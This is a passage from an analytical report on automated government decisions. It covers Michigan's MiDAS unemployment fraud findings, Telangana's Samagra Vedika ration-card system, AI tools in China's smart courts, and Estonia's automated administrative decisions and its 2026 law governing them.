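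Administrative law judges, who hear appeals against the agency, saw these faults within months of the launch. A state audit found that they upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings before them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). They reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. But each ruling concerned one person, and the queue for all appeals grew to more than 26,000 cases by April 2015.

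An appeal did not always stop the agency from taking the money. Grant Bauserman, a former employee of Eaton Aeroquip, received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested on time. The agency seized his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to every payment and returned the money.

### How many findings were wrong

The agency stopped automated fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told Moffett-Massey that the system was finding fraud too often. In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had reviewed some of the cases and found the system wrong in 93 percent of them.

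A fuller review, described in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. Investigators probably caught some errors, but they may also have received the more suspicious cases, and a 44 percent reversal rate is still far too high for a process that included human review.

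These figures cover findings of fraud, not overpayment. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. In others, averaging had put wages in the wrong weeks. Appeals usually worked for those who used them, but they had resolved only 4,955 further cases, about 7 percent of the total.

The state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017). The Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* reports that the fund that received the agency's penalties and interest had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. The state therefore had a financial interest in the fraud findings, though this does not show that officials acted on it.

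### A decade in court

A federal settlement in early 2017 committed the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to the reforms it had made since 2015, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified.

Compensation took longer. Bauserman and others sued the agency for taking their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard. The state argued first that they had sued too late and then that Michigan's constitution gave them no right to damages. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the constitution did give them that right. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an older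 test, under which the claimants could not recover damages.

The state settled for $20 million three months later, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS went live. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) cites the agency's figure of about 40,000 people wrongly accused. Only those who had lost money without a hearing qualified for the settlement. Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni and Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* counts just over 3,000 of them.

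The claimants in the *Cahoo* case did worse. In 2019 the federal appeals court let their due-process claim proceed, but in 2023 it held that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune. By then only four claimants remained in that appeal, and all had received notices months or years before they lost any money. The court did not decide whether such notices were inadequate, but no earlier case had clearly established that they were.

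In 2023 the agency hired Deloitte to build a replacement for MiDAS. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) gave 2025 as the expected date for the full system.

### Matching households to records in Telangana

Poor households in Telangana need a food security card, or ration card, to buy subsidized grain. Officials used to check applicants by visiting their homes and inspecting documents. In 2016 a private company, Posidex Technologies, built a system called Samagra Vedika, at first to help the Hyderabad police profile people of interest. The state gave it to the officials checking applicants that same year, and by 2018 most of the state's welfare schemes used it.

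The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes the software the state uses to check eligibility for benefits. The software searches as many as 30 government databases for records that seem to belong to a claimant's family. Because names and addresses vary between databases, it uses machine learning to estimate whether two entries refer to the same person. If a close enough match indicates that the household broke a rule, such as the ban on owning a car, the system marks the household ineligible. An official can disagree, but must give reasons and evidence.

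Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, had her benefit card cancelled in 2016. In 2021 officials rejected her application for a new one because the system had wrongly matched her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with Syed Hyder Ali, a car owner. She traced the car's owner with help from a charity, and officials accepted that the match was wrong. They then refused her again, saying her family earned too much, which the investigation found was also untrue. A short home visit might have settled both questions.

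The state presented Samagra Vedika as a cure for corruption. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in its information technology department, said that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and were open to abuse, whereas the new method was "transparent and accountable". Discretion can indeed hide bribery, but the state refused to release the software's source code, saying that the company had rights over it. Amnesty International (2024) had to abandon an audit because it could not access the software.

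### The cancelled cards and the Supreme Court

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. Some of the cancellations must have had a cause other than the algorithm, because the period begins two years before the state adopted it, but news reports often attribute the whole number to the algorithm.

S. Q. Masood, a social activist, challenged the cancellations. The state's High Court dismissed the case in March 2021. In April 2022, the Supreme Court of India's order in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022) required field checks of every card cancelled under directives that the central government had issued in 2016. The order puts the number of these cards at 1.9 million, while Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* gives 2.1 million. The judges also told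 the state's most senior official to explain what checks, if any, had preceded the cancellations. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports that the judges objected to cancelling cards before verifying them.

By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for a new check and processed 205,734. It approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5 percent. This is the best available figure for wrongful exclusion, but it is rough. About three-quarters of the households had not applied, and some of those may have been the least able to. However, people with a good case were probably more likely to apply, and some may have become eligible only after losing their cards.

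The government had said that the system linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5 percent of cases, and that it had corrected most of these errors. Ranjan added that several departments had tested the system on samples and found "very high levels of accuracy". Neither the state nor Posidex has published data that could verify these claims.

In November 2023 the High Court found two women eligible, but they still had to wait for the state to issue new ration cards, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. Bismillah Bee was still waiting in January 2024, more than seven years after losing hers. The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that the state, under a new government, was using the same software that month to process applications for new cards.

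### What the two cases share and where they differ

Both governments treated a discrepancy between databases as evidence against the claimant, and left it to people with little money or help to find the error. Michigan removed the examiner who would have asked whether a mistake was deliberate. Telangana kept an official in the process but made it easier to accept the computer's result than to reject it. It also cancelled cards without first hearing from the households.

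Michigan's claimants had better remedies than Telangana's cardholders. They had a formal right of appeal, federal officials who could enforce national rules, and lawsuits that forced the agency to produce its records. In Telangana, the main remedy was an order to repeat the checks, and the government that had cancelled the cards carried it out.

The case that modernization sped up delegation is stronger for Michigan, where the agency set out to automate as much as it could and passed over a design that kept an examiner. In Telangana, the cancellations began before the state introduced the Samagra Vedika software, and the central government was also pressing for ineligible households to lose their cards. The state might well have cancelled many cards without the software, though it probably would not have mistaken a rickshaw puller for a car owner.

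## China's smart courts: national targets and AI assistance for judges

China has put AI into its courts through a national programme with published deadlines. The software finds similar cases, checks evidence, suggests sentences and drafts judgments. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) describes this as arguably the most advanced use of AI in judging anywhere. Under official policy, AI only assists and a judge decides every case. Unlike Michigan's fraud system, the software therefore has real authority only if judges rarely depart from its advice. How often they do depends partly on the consequences they face for it.

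Some evidence checks are little more than checklists, sentencing tools make predictions from past judgments, and the newest tools are language models. None of them is the "robot judge" described in popular reports, which have also claimed that Estonia has one.

### From local experiments to national deadlines

Some courts tried such software long before the national programme. In 2006 a district court in Zibo introduced sentencing software it had developed with a technology company, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025). Courts elsewhere were digitizing their files and procedures. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) traces this work back about two decades and finds that it sped up after the Communist Party adopted a new judicial reform agenda in 2014.

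Building "smart courts" soon became the goal. The China Story's *Smart Courts* quotes the 2017 national AI plan, which defines a smart court as having a data platform that brings together trials, personnel, the publication of court information and "dynamic monitoring". Such a court also uses AI for tasks like collecting evidence.

Each court pays for its own software, so the programme consists of tens of thousands of local systems that the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, tries to connect. *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) explains how. Its lead author directed the top court's information centre, so this is the builders' own account. The top court has scored courts on their progress since 2017. The national score rose from 72 that year to 88 in 2020, then fell to 84 when the court raised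 its standards. The paper also lists 65 indicators for evaluating the systems, such as network bandwidth, response times and the number of users, but none of them measures whether judgments are correct.

In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) set two deadlines. By 2025 the courts were to have an improved system of AI applications that provided "all-round intelligent support" and relieved judges of administrative work. By 2030 AI is to support the whole judicial process at a high level. The document gives no figure or test for either target, so a court could plausibly claim to have met the 2025 target by installing software. The top court set the 2025 deadline almost two years before it had its own language model.

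### Why the courts want AI

The most obvious reason is the number of cases. Chinese courts accepted about 37.5 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, 10.8 percent more than the year before, according to Zhu's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (2026). In an interview with the AI Now Institute, the law professor Zhuhao Wang said that judges were badly paid and overworked, and that they had perhaps the highest rate of death from overwork in the country's civil service. Wang did not expect there to be enough judges in the short term.

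The courts also want judges to decide similar cases alike, which is reasonable because a thief's sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. Papagianneas's *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice?*, a review of Chinese scholarship, lists consistency as one of four ideas that guide the debate, along with efficiency, fairness, and transparency and supervision.

Supervision here means control over judges. Chinese courts work much like a bureaucracy. Traditionally, a junior judge decided routine cases but reported difficult ones to a presiding judge, who might take them to the division's leaders. Those leaders could then pass them on to the court's adjudication committee. Court leaders can still step in through a procedure called "trial supervision and management". Papagianneas argues that software makes this easier by helping leaders find the cases in which they want to intervene,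 while leaving ordinary cases to the law. A platform in the Sichuan city of Yibin covers all court staff and every stage of each case. According to an official report on the platform, cited by the Jamestown Foundation, many judges had been resisting supervision.

According to the procurement document *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, the Shanghai High People's Court began its "digital court" project in 2023 with trial supervision, in the form of automatic warnings about flaws in cases. Tools to help judges with their work come only in the second phase.

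Prestige matters too. Under the 2022 opinions, the courts' AI rules are to become a widely acknowledged model by 2030. Xu and colleagues boast that the World Bank ranked China first in 2020 for the quality of its judicial process. Cui (2017), then president of Shanghai's high court, wrote in *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative* that AI was helping to modernize the city's courts. The essay opens with AlphaGo, the Google program famous for playing the board game Go against human champions.

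Local governments also have their own AI goals. Shenzhen wants to be an "AI pioneer city" and has offered up to 50 million yuan a year to open public services and other fields to AI products, according to the Legislative Council Secretariat's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet for Hong Kong legislators. But the city's court already had an AI system when the city adopted this policy in December 2024, so the policy cannot be why the court built it.

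### What the software does at each stage

Chinese courts received more than 11.43 million cases online in 2021, according to China Daily's *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025* (2022). Once a case is filed, software can sort the documents, extract basic information and separate simple cases from complex ones. Most of this is clerical, but a complex case that the software classes as simple may get less attention than it needs.

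Shanghai's 206 system, which the city's high court developed with the AI company iFlyTek, has the best-known evidence checks. More than 400 court officials, prosecutors and police officers advised about 300 company staff on the legal standards. The software checks whether a criminal file contains each required piece of evidence. It can show that a confession is missing, but not whether the police obtained it by force. It can therefore hardly prevent the police from fabricating evidence, although a Shanghai police officer cited by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice said it made this impossible.

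Other software looks for similar cases. A system in Inner Mongolia searches more than 120 million judgments and gives the judge a report on similar cases, the relevant law, and other cases involving the same parties.

The simplest sentencing tools show the judge the average sentence in similar past cases. In a drunk-driving case, the judge first selects factors such as the blood alcohol level and the damage caused. The 206 system instead learns from past verdicts. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) reports that the system considers more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victims have forgiven the suspect.

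Prosecutors also use these predictions. In Wu and Lin's example, a prosecutor shows a suspect a predicted sentence of three to five years and offers to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. Such plea agreements now account for 87 percent of criminal cases in China. A prediction can therefore have much of its effect on a case before a judge sees the file, and rules on judges' use of AI do not cover prosecutors' use of it.

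Software can help write the judgment once the judge has decided. Before it had today's language models, Hainan's high court used a system that extracted the key facts and drew on earlier rulings. The system reportedly cut the time needed to write judgments by 70 percent.

Finally, some courts compare the result with what the software expected. Jiangsu's high court has a platform that takes material from the case file automatically, predicts a sentence and calculates how far the judge's sentence differs from it. If the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, it issues a warning. Suppose the platform predicts 24 months for a theft, but the judge imposes 18 because the defendant returned the money. Measured as a share of the prediction, the deviation is 25 percent:

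(24 − 18) / 24 = 0.25

With a threshold of 20 percent, this sentence would trigger a warning, and so would the same sentence from a judge who had taken a bribe. The software cannot distinguish the two cases, so a supervisor has to find out which it is.

### The Faxin model and Shenzhen's system

In November 2024 the top court introduced its own language model, Faxin. Sprick's *AI for China's Courts* reports that a Tsinghua University laboratory and Modelbest, a company with roots in the university, developed it under the management of the court's publishing house. Its training data came from four official collections: almost 160 million published judgments, a much smaller set of selected and edited cases, a library of laws and legal writing, and a service that answers legal questions from court staff. The promotional material describes the model's content as secure and authoritative, with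 "a correct political orientation". It is unclear how the court tested the model.

The choice of training data gives the top court a new way to influence lower courts. The court already issues interpretations and model cases, which judges have to find, read and apply. If an AI system trained on selected cases drafts the judgment, the preferences of the people who chose those cases can enter the text without the judge looking anything up. Bovens and Zouridis described this shift of discretion to designers in Dutch agencies, although in China the designers work for the top court.

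Shenzhen's intermediate court built its system on the top court's model and added its own research, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. The system covers 85 procedures in civil, criminal and administrative cases, from filing and document review to hearings and drafting. China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) reports that preparing a document now takes less than five minutes instead of an hour.

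Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied how judges in Shenzhen work with a large language model. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. This order helps protect the judge's independence, because the judge chooses an outcome before seeing any draft. But judges who have to write out their own reasons sometimes discover that those reasons don't hold up. The model can produce plausible reasons for either side, so a judge who uses it may never notice that the original reasons were weak.

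### What 744 cases per judge can and cannot show

Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, up from 495 in 2024. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports these figures from the court, along with a plan to introduce the AI system in dozens more cities. The increase is just over 50 percent, close to the figure in the title, but it is much less clear how much of it was due to AI.

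Part of the increase may reflect a larger caseload. If Shenzhen's caseload had grown at the national rate of 10.8 percent, with the same number of judges, each would have handled about 548 cases, which would account for roughly a fifth of the rise. The court could also have hired more assistants, sent more disputes through simplified procedures or received more easy cases, such as unpaid loans. Shenzhen's judges each handled 261 more cases than the average in Guangdong province, which implies a provincial average of 483. To measure the system's effect, we would also need to know how fast the rest of the province was improving without it.

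The figures also don't measure quality. In a year of about 250 working days, 744 cases come to roughly three a day, including hearings, reading and writing. Some of these cases need little thought, and a judge who no longer formats documents has more time for the rest. But a judge could reach the same number by accepting drafts without reading them properly. The appeal rate, the share of judgments that higher courts overturned, and an independent review of a sample of judgments would help show which was happening. If more litigants appealed, the extra work for other judges would offset some of the saving in Shenzhen.

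The evidence from Shanghai is somewhat better, as Wu and Lin had access to data from the prosecution service. Cases with AI assistance took 23 percent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 percent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6 percent of the others. These figures may reflect real improvement, as Wu and Lin believe, but prosecutors may also have used the system more often in straightforward cases, which are faster and less controversial anyway. Judges can also consult the 206 system themselves, and a judge and prosecutor who start from the same predicted sentence will tend to agree, whether or not the prediction is right.

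### Whether a judge can ignore the software

The 2022 opinions formally bar AI from replacing the judge in any case, however far the technology advances. AI results are for reference only, and whoever makes a decision is responsible for it. Users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

Chen's *South China Morning Post* article, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, gave a very different picture, reporting that judges had to consult AI in every case and explain in writing whenever they rejected its recommendation. If this were a national rule, it would come close to delegation, because overworked judges would have to do extra work only when they disagreed with the AI. Telangana's officials were in much the same position.

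But the evidence for a national rule is weak. Chen's source was the paper by Xu and colleagues, which only lists the recommendation tools among aids for judges and mentions no duty to consult AI or to explain rejecting its recommendations. The newspaper also seems to have overstated the paper's claim about workload. It reported that AI had cut judges' workload by more than a third, whereas the paper claims a cut of more than 30 percent in their clerical work. A local court may well require explanations, and the top court may have had an internal rule in 2022, but such a rule would be hard to reconcile with the right to decline AI that the court announced that December.

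Deviation warnings could have a similar effect without any such rule. In Jiangsu, the platform makes its prediction from the case file, so the judge does not have to request one. A judge could exercise the right to ignore AI advice and still receive a warning for departing from it. The 2022 opinions promote both the right and the warnings without explaining how they work together.

The effect of a warning depends on who sees it. Every Chinese court has a committee that evaluates its judges, and the top court's new unified platform allows each case to be supervised from beginning to end. Zhu's article also mentions a system in which senior court leaders review cases, a particular concern of the top court's president, Zhang Jun. One experienced judge told Susan Finder, the article's editor, that courts even have performance indicators for the advice they give to outside bodies. In 2025 the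 courts investigated and disciplined 995 local court staff. There is no evidence that any of them had ignored an algorithm, but such a system gives a cautious judge good reason to avoid attracting attention.

Some of the influence does not depend on supervision. Wu and Lin found that prosecutors who saw the predicted sentence first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts called for a different one. They suggest that judges form an opinion before consulting AI, as Shenzhen's judges apparently do. Experiments on how people respond to machine advice can help show whether this would be enough. Wu and Lin also worry that officials will use the system's complexity to avoid blame, which would undermine the principle that the judge is responsible.

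### The top court's caution and its critics

The top court has become more guarded in public. On 9 March 2026, Zhang Jun told the national legislature that developing AI for trials must proceed "steadily and prudently", according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). He restated the 2022 principle that AI must remain an assistant and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, but he set no new limit on what the tools may do. The court's plan for the year still included expanding digital courts, and Shenzhen was preparing to export its system.

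In September 2025 Liu Guixiang, a judge on China's top court, warned of bias, opacity and leaks of private information (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*). Li Bin, a partner at a Beijing law firm, told Caixin that judges should read the details of a case themselves instead of relying on an AI summary. A law professor quoted by Chen feared "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital". This concern is understandable because private companies help write the software and then treat it as a trade secret.

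Foreign researchers disagree about whether the technology is more dangerous if it works or if it fails. *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?* (Chen and Li, 2020) found that few other countries had tried to exploit technology in court as much as China. Stern, Liebman and colleagues warn in *Automating Fairness?* that enthusiasm for governing by algorithm may accompany attacks on judges' authority. They also suspect that courts adopt AI partly for political gain. The China Story's article compares technology to a "cheat code" that lets the state avoid slow structural reform.

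Official figures suggest that almost every court has the tools. According to a 2023 report cited by Sprick, more than 97 percent of courts used software that suggests similar cases, 98 percent used generative AI and 91 percent used sentencing tools. The generative AI figure is surprisingly high for that year and may include older programs that fill in templates. The percentages also count courts rather than cases, so a court where one judge opened the sentencing tool once would count the same as one where every judge relied on it. Papagianneas's account of supervision is similarly limited because it examines how officials designed the platforms, not how judges use them.

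The tools may also not be very good at law. Wang called most court technologies "fairly elementary", though that description fits transcription and filing software better than Shenzhen's language model. In the results Sprick examined from LawBench, a Chinese test for legal AI, models did very well at predicting sentences and calculating damages in criminal cases, but much worse at citing the right article of a law or applying it sensibly. Faxin's results on this test are not public, and newer models are probably better. Still, the pattern is worrying for sentencing. A model can learn from past cases that a certain theft usually leads to two years in prison without being able to give the legal reason, so accurate predictions are not evidence of good legal judgment.

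### Safeguards that were weak from the start

In Australia and Michigan, officials went ahead with automation despite legal advice or federal rules. No similar conduct has come to light in China, but no independent inquiry has forced the courts to release their internal records. On the public evidence, the main problem is that several safeguards were weak or absent before the courts adopted AI.

No law specifically governs AI in court. The 2022 opinions are guidance that nobody can enforce directly, and they set no penalty for courts that ignore them. The body that wrote them also promotes the programme, builds the national model and scores lower courts on their progress. The general law on judges still applies, so a court could discipline a judge for misusing AI.

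Parties have little chance to object to the use of AI. A defendant can appeal against a sentence but can hardly dispute a prediction that has not been disclosed. The opinions call for transparency, but the duty they create is to let the "relevant authoritative entities" examine the systems. They do not specify whether a court must tell the parties that it has used AI. Lim and Akdemir argue that the shared vocabulary can mislead, because transparency in common-law countries is supposed to let the parties challenge a decision, while in China it makes the process visible to the authorities who supervise it. Wu and Lin found that defence lawyers in Shanghai had no access to the 206 system and often did not know that the prosecution was using it.

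The courts have been stricter with lawyers. In 2025 the maritime court in Xiamen ruled that lawyers must fully disclose their use of AI in civil proceedings, then issued guidelines for litigants. Requiring the same of judges and prosecutors would take little effort and would not slow down any cases.

The courts' testing is harder to assess. Unlike Robodebt's designers, the courts tried the tools in one place before spreading them, as with the 206 system in Shanghai and the language model in Shenzhen. But the results that officials publish are mostly about speed. Shanghai's contract for its new assistance tools allows 12 months for the whole project, including one month of trial operation, before judges at all levels of the city's courts use them. A month is long enough to find out whether the software crashes, but not whether its suggestions lead to worse judgments, because few of the appeals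 would have been decided by then.

Judicial independence in China was limited long before courts adopted digital files and AI. Court leaders could already influence difficult cases, and the Party reserved the right to intervene. A judge who follows an AI prediction may sometimes be freer of local pressure than one who has to ask the division chief. But the national programme probably made supervision easier and more thorough, since a leader who once heard only about the cases that judges chose to report can now receive a warning about any case.

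## Estonia: the robot judge that was not built, and the automated decisions that were

Estonia has never had an AI judge, although reports since 2019 have often claimed that it has one. It has automated other decisions, mostly in public administration and mostly with fixed rules. Computers there issue tax notices that no official has seen, and a computer has approved tree felling within seconds. In Estonia, unlike in Australia and Michigan, the highest court dealt with the problem in a fairly small case, and parliament later wrote general limits into law.

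### A magazine article and a late denial

On 25 March 2019 the American magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge". It would decide claims of less than €7,000 and help clear a backlog. The two sides would upload their documents, the software would give a decision, and the loser could appeal to a human judge. The article described an early-stage project, but many later accounts treated the robot judge as a working system.

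In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the *Wired* article misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition". The story was almost three years old by then. Estonia promotes itself as "the world's most advanced digital society", so its officials may have felt little urgency to correct a story that made the country look even more advanced.

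The denial also left room for automation. In the same statement, the ministry said it wanted to automate procedural steps in every type of case, including procedural decisions where possible. It thought one simple debt-collection procedure could become fully automatic, and it did not rule out using AI to assist judges. In 2020 the Chief Justice, Villu Kõve, had gone further. He thought AI might one day settle some standard matters entirely, as long as they involved no discretion, with people stepping in only for disputes or appeals. That is fairly close to what *Wired* described, so at least one senior judge had considered the idea, even if the ministry had no project.

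### The order for payment

The debt procedure the ministry had in mind, called the order for payment, is the closest thing Estonia has to a robot judge. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) describes it as semi-automated. It covers money claims of up to €8,000, and a single department of Pärnu County Court handles all of them. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The creditor applies through the national e-File system, which is the only way to apply.
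2. The software generates the documents, sends them out and keeps track of the deadlines.
3. Court staff check that the court has jurisdiction and that the papers have properly reached the debtor. In 2022 they still looked up some addresses by hand.
4. A debtor who disputes the claim can object, which takes it out of the fast procedure.
5. If the debtor does nothing, the software prepares a payment order from the information the parties have supplied. The creditor can enforce this order like a judgment.

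In 2022 about half of all civil cases went through this department. The software follows fixed rules. The ministry named only two court projects that used machine learning at the time, one to transcribe hearings and one to remove personal details from judgments.

As with Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system, failing to reply counts against the person who receives the letter. But the order for payment has two protections that those schemes lacked. People check that the papers have arrived, which Michigan failed to do. A debtor can object without first disproving the claim, and if the creditor persists, the case goes to ordinary proceedings, where the creditor has to prove the debt. The court also has no financial interest in the result, unlike an agency recovering its own money.

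The procedure still has weaknesses. None of the staff checks described by the Oxford Institute covers whether the debt exists, so a creditor with a false claim can win if the debtor ignores the letter. Parties can read in the official description that their case is in a fast procedure, but it does not expressly mention that software produces the initial decision. Adding a sentence to the letter would fix this omission at almost no cost.

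Elsewhere in the courts, AI mostly does clerical work. A speech-recognition program called Salme transcribes hearings with a reported accuracy of about 92 percent, and clerks correct the text. If that figure is the share of words transcribed correctly, the transcript of a 5,000-word hearing would contain about 400 errors. The anonymization program, Krat, at first misidentified names, addresses and personal identification numbers, and staff had to recheck its output.

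The courts' development plan for 2024–2030 is more ambitious. In the first phase, AI would take over routine tasks such as translation and document handling. In the second, it would manage simpler procedures, analyse evidence and help draft decisions, especially in standardized cases. Judges would keep final responsibility, as they do in China. As of March 2026, Estonia had no binding domestic rules on AI in the courts, though EU law applies. Viljar Peep, the ministry's project manager for judicial reform, said in July 2025 that nobody really knew how legal professionals were using freely available AI tools.

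### Permission to automate, one field at a time

Estonian agencies have gone further than the courts in automating decisions. In 2019 parliament authorized automated decisions in taxation, environmental fees and unemployment insurance. Much of this work is simple calculation, as with land tax. Unemployment insurance is harder because the reason someone left a job may be disputed, and a record of the employer's stated reason doesn't show whether it is true.

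An automated decision may exist only as a database record. In June 2026 the justice ministry showed members of the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, how this works for the motor vehicle tax, according to committee minutes (Riigikogu, 2026). The database holds the content of the decision, the name of the person it concerns, the date and the payment deadlines, and the authorities treat the decision as valid on that basis alone. The system creates a file only when somebody downloads the decision, and then adds an electronic stamp to confirm which agency it came from.

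Authorizing automation field by field has an advantage over what happened in Australia, because parliament decides where computers may act alone. But permission alone does not determine how the computer must handle an unusual case or what the agency must tell the person affected. The GDPR leaves such details to national law. In 2026 the Riigikogu acknowledged that agencies were already using automated procedures in several fields without an explicit legal framework defining their limits. One of these fields was forest-cutting permits, which was not among the three that parliament had authorized in 2019.

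### Felling permits within seconds

An Estonian landowner who wants to cut trees notifies the Environmental Board, and may start once the board has registered the notice. The board's computer system could register a notice within seconds. In the Päraküla case, it approved notices for felling in a green network, an area that planners have set aside to keep natural habitats connected. Nobody had programmed the system to take green networks into account, so it treated these notices like any others, and no official looked at them.

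Estonia's Supreme Court ruled that the permits were unlawful. An agency may let a computer handle typical cases, but a human official has to deal with atypical ones. Pilving, who chairs the court's administrative law chamber and co-wrote the 2020 paper on automated administration in Estonia, has used the case to illustrate the problems of automated decision-making.

Päraküla illustrates what Bovens and Zouridis meant by discretion moving to the designers. An official with a map might have noticed the green network and asked whether felling there was acceptable. Under the automated system, whoever drew up the list of checks in effect answered that question for every green network in the country, probably without realizing it.

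The case also differs from the welfare scandals because the person who receives the decision has no reason to contest it. People who receive a false debt have every reason to complain, even if they often fail, but a landowner who receives a permit in seconds is happy with it. The people who lose are neighbours and others who care about the forest, and they may learn of the permit only when the felling starts. A court cannot restore an old tree the way it can cancel a debt and order a refund. Fast approval is therefore risky for decisions like these even when the agency offers a good appeal procedure, because the harm may be complete before anyone can use it.

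The ruling's usefulness depends on whether a system can recognize an atypical case. A system can pass a case to an official if its designers anticipated that kind of exception, but green networks caused trouble because the designers had not anticipated them. An agency that reads the ruling narrowly could add green networks to its list of exceptions and continue as before until someone found the next omission.

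Pilving also describes a case in which software blocked an applicant without making a decision. Tammer needed to file an application through the police portal, but long waiting lists kept him from getting the required psychiatrist's certificate in time. The portal did not let him submit the application without it, whereas a clerk could have taken the papers and told him to bring the certificate later. The Supreme Court excused his late filing because Estonia's Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to accept an incomplete application and set a deadline for completing it.

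The majority of the judges did not find the portal's design unlawful. A dissenting opinion argued that such portals should accept incomplete applications and help people correct them. The dissent seems more practical. The majority helped Tammer, but the next applicant who meets the same obstacle may give up, and someone who never manages to file has no decision to appeal.

### A general law for automated decisions

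Bill 866 SE, which amends the Administrative Procedure Act, replaces the field-by-field approach with a general framework for automated decisions across the administration. It passed its first reading on 6 May 2026, and the Riigikogu adopted it on 17 June by 46 votes to 7, with two abstentions. The government's aims were speed, efficiency and lawfulness. An earlier bill on the same subject, 634 SE, had lapsed when parliament's term ended.

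The Supreme Court criticized how the draft dealt with discretion. It warned that a computer might fail to detect exceptional cases, and noted that agencies would have no duty to audit their systems. The University of Tartu's law faculty raised similar concerns in *Arvamus Haldusmenetluse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnoule* (2026). It objected that the draft did not separate discretionary decisions from routine ones, and that a machine has a limited ability to give reasons. The faculty also thought the government's explanatory memorandum gave too little attention to fundamental rights.

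On 4 June, parliament's constitutional committee backed an amendment that allows an agency to automate a discretionary decision only if a special law provides for this and sets out the procedure. Six members voted for it and one abstained. The conservative opposition party Isamaa wanted a complete ban, which would also have covered decisions involving vague legal terms. The committee rejected this by six votes to one.

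The difference between discretion and a vague term matters because the committee's amendment requires a special law to automate discretionary decisions, but not decisions that depend on interpreting a vague term. If a law allows an agency to waive a fee, an official has a choice even when all the facts are clear. If the law instead requires the agency to waive the fee for anyone with a "good reason" for paying late, the official must decide what counts as a good reason, but has no choice once there is one.

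Illimar Pärnamägi, a justice ministry official, told the committee that a limit on vague terms would block automation even where it was feasible. He has a point, because vague terms are common in legislation and years of practice have given some of them a settled meaning. But others still require someone to judge each case. If a designer lists ten good reasons, the system will refuse a person who has an eleventh, even though it exercised no discretion in the legal sense. This is much the same problem as the missing green networks.

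The law does give applicants and other parties to a procedure the right to contact a human official and to be heard. The agency must tell them about these rights and explain how the automated procedure works, so that they understand the reasons for the decision and how to challenge it. This could be very useful to someone in a dispute over unemployment benefit, but it would have helped the objectors in Päraküla less. A system that has no data on the green network cannot detect that a felling notice affects anyone besides the landowner, so it would not notify them.

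### The missing audit and the electronic stamp

An audit is a better way to find exceptions that nobody has reported. None of the four amendments the committee considered would have required one.

A made-up example shows how useful even a small audit could be. Suppose a system receives 10,000 applications, of which 200 are atypical. It recognizes 150 of these and passes them to officials, but it approves the other 50 along with the 9,800 ordinary ones. If an auditor picks 500 of the 9,850 automatic approvals at random, the expected number of wrong ones in the sample is about 2.5:

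500 × 50 / 9,850 ≈ 2.5

An official who reads 500 of the 10,000 files has about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one permit in a green network. One may be enough, because the auditor can then ask how many others there are. This only works if the auditor uses information the system does not, for example by comparing each permit with the municipal plan. An auditor who only repeated the programmed checks would find nothing wrong.

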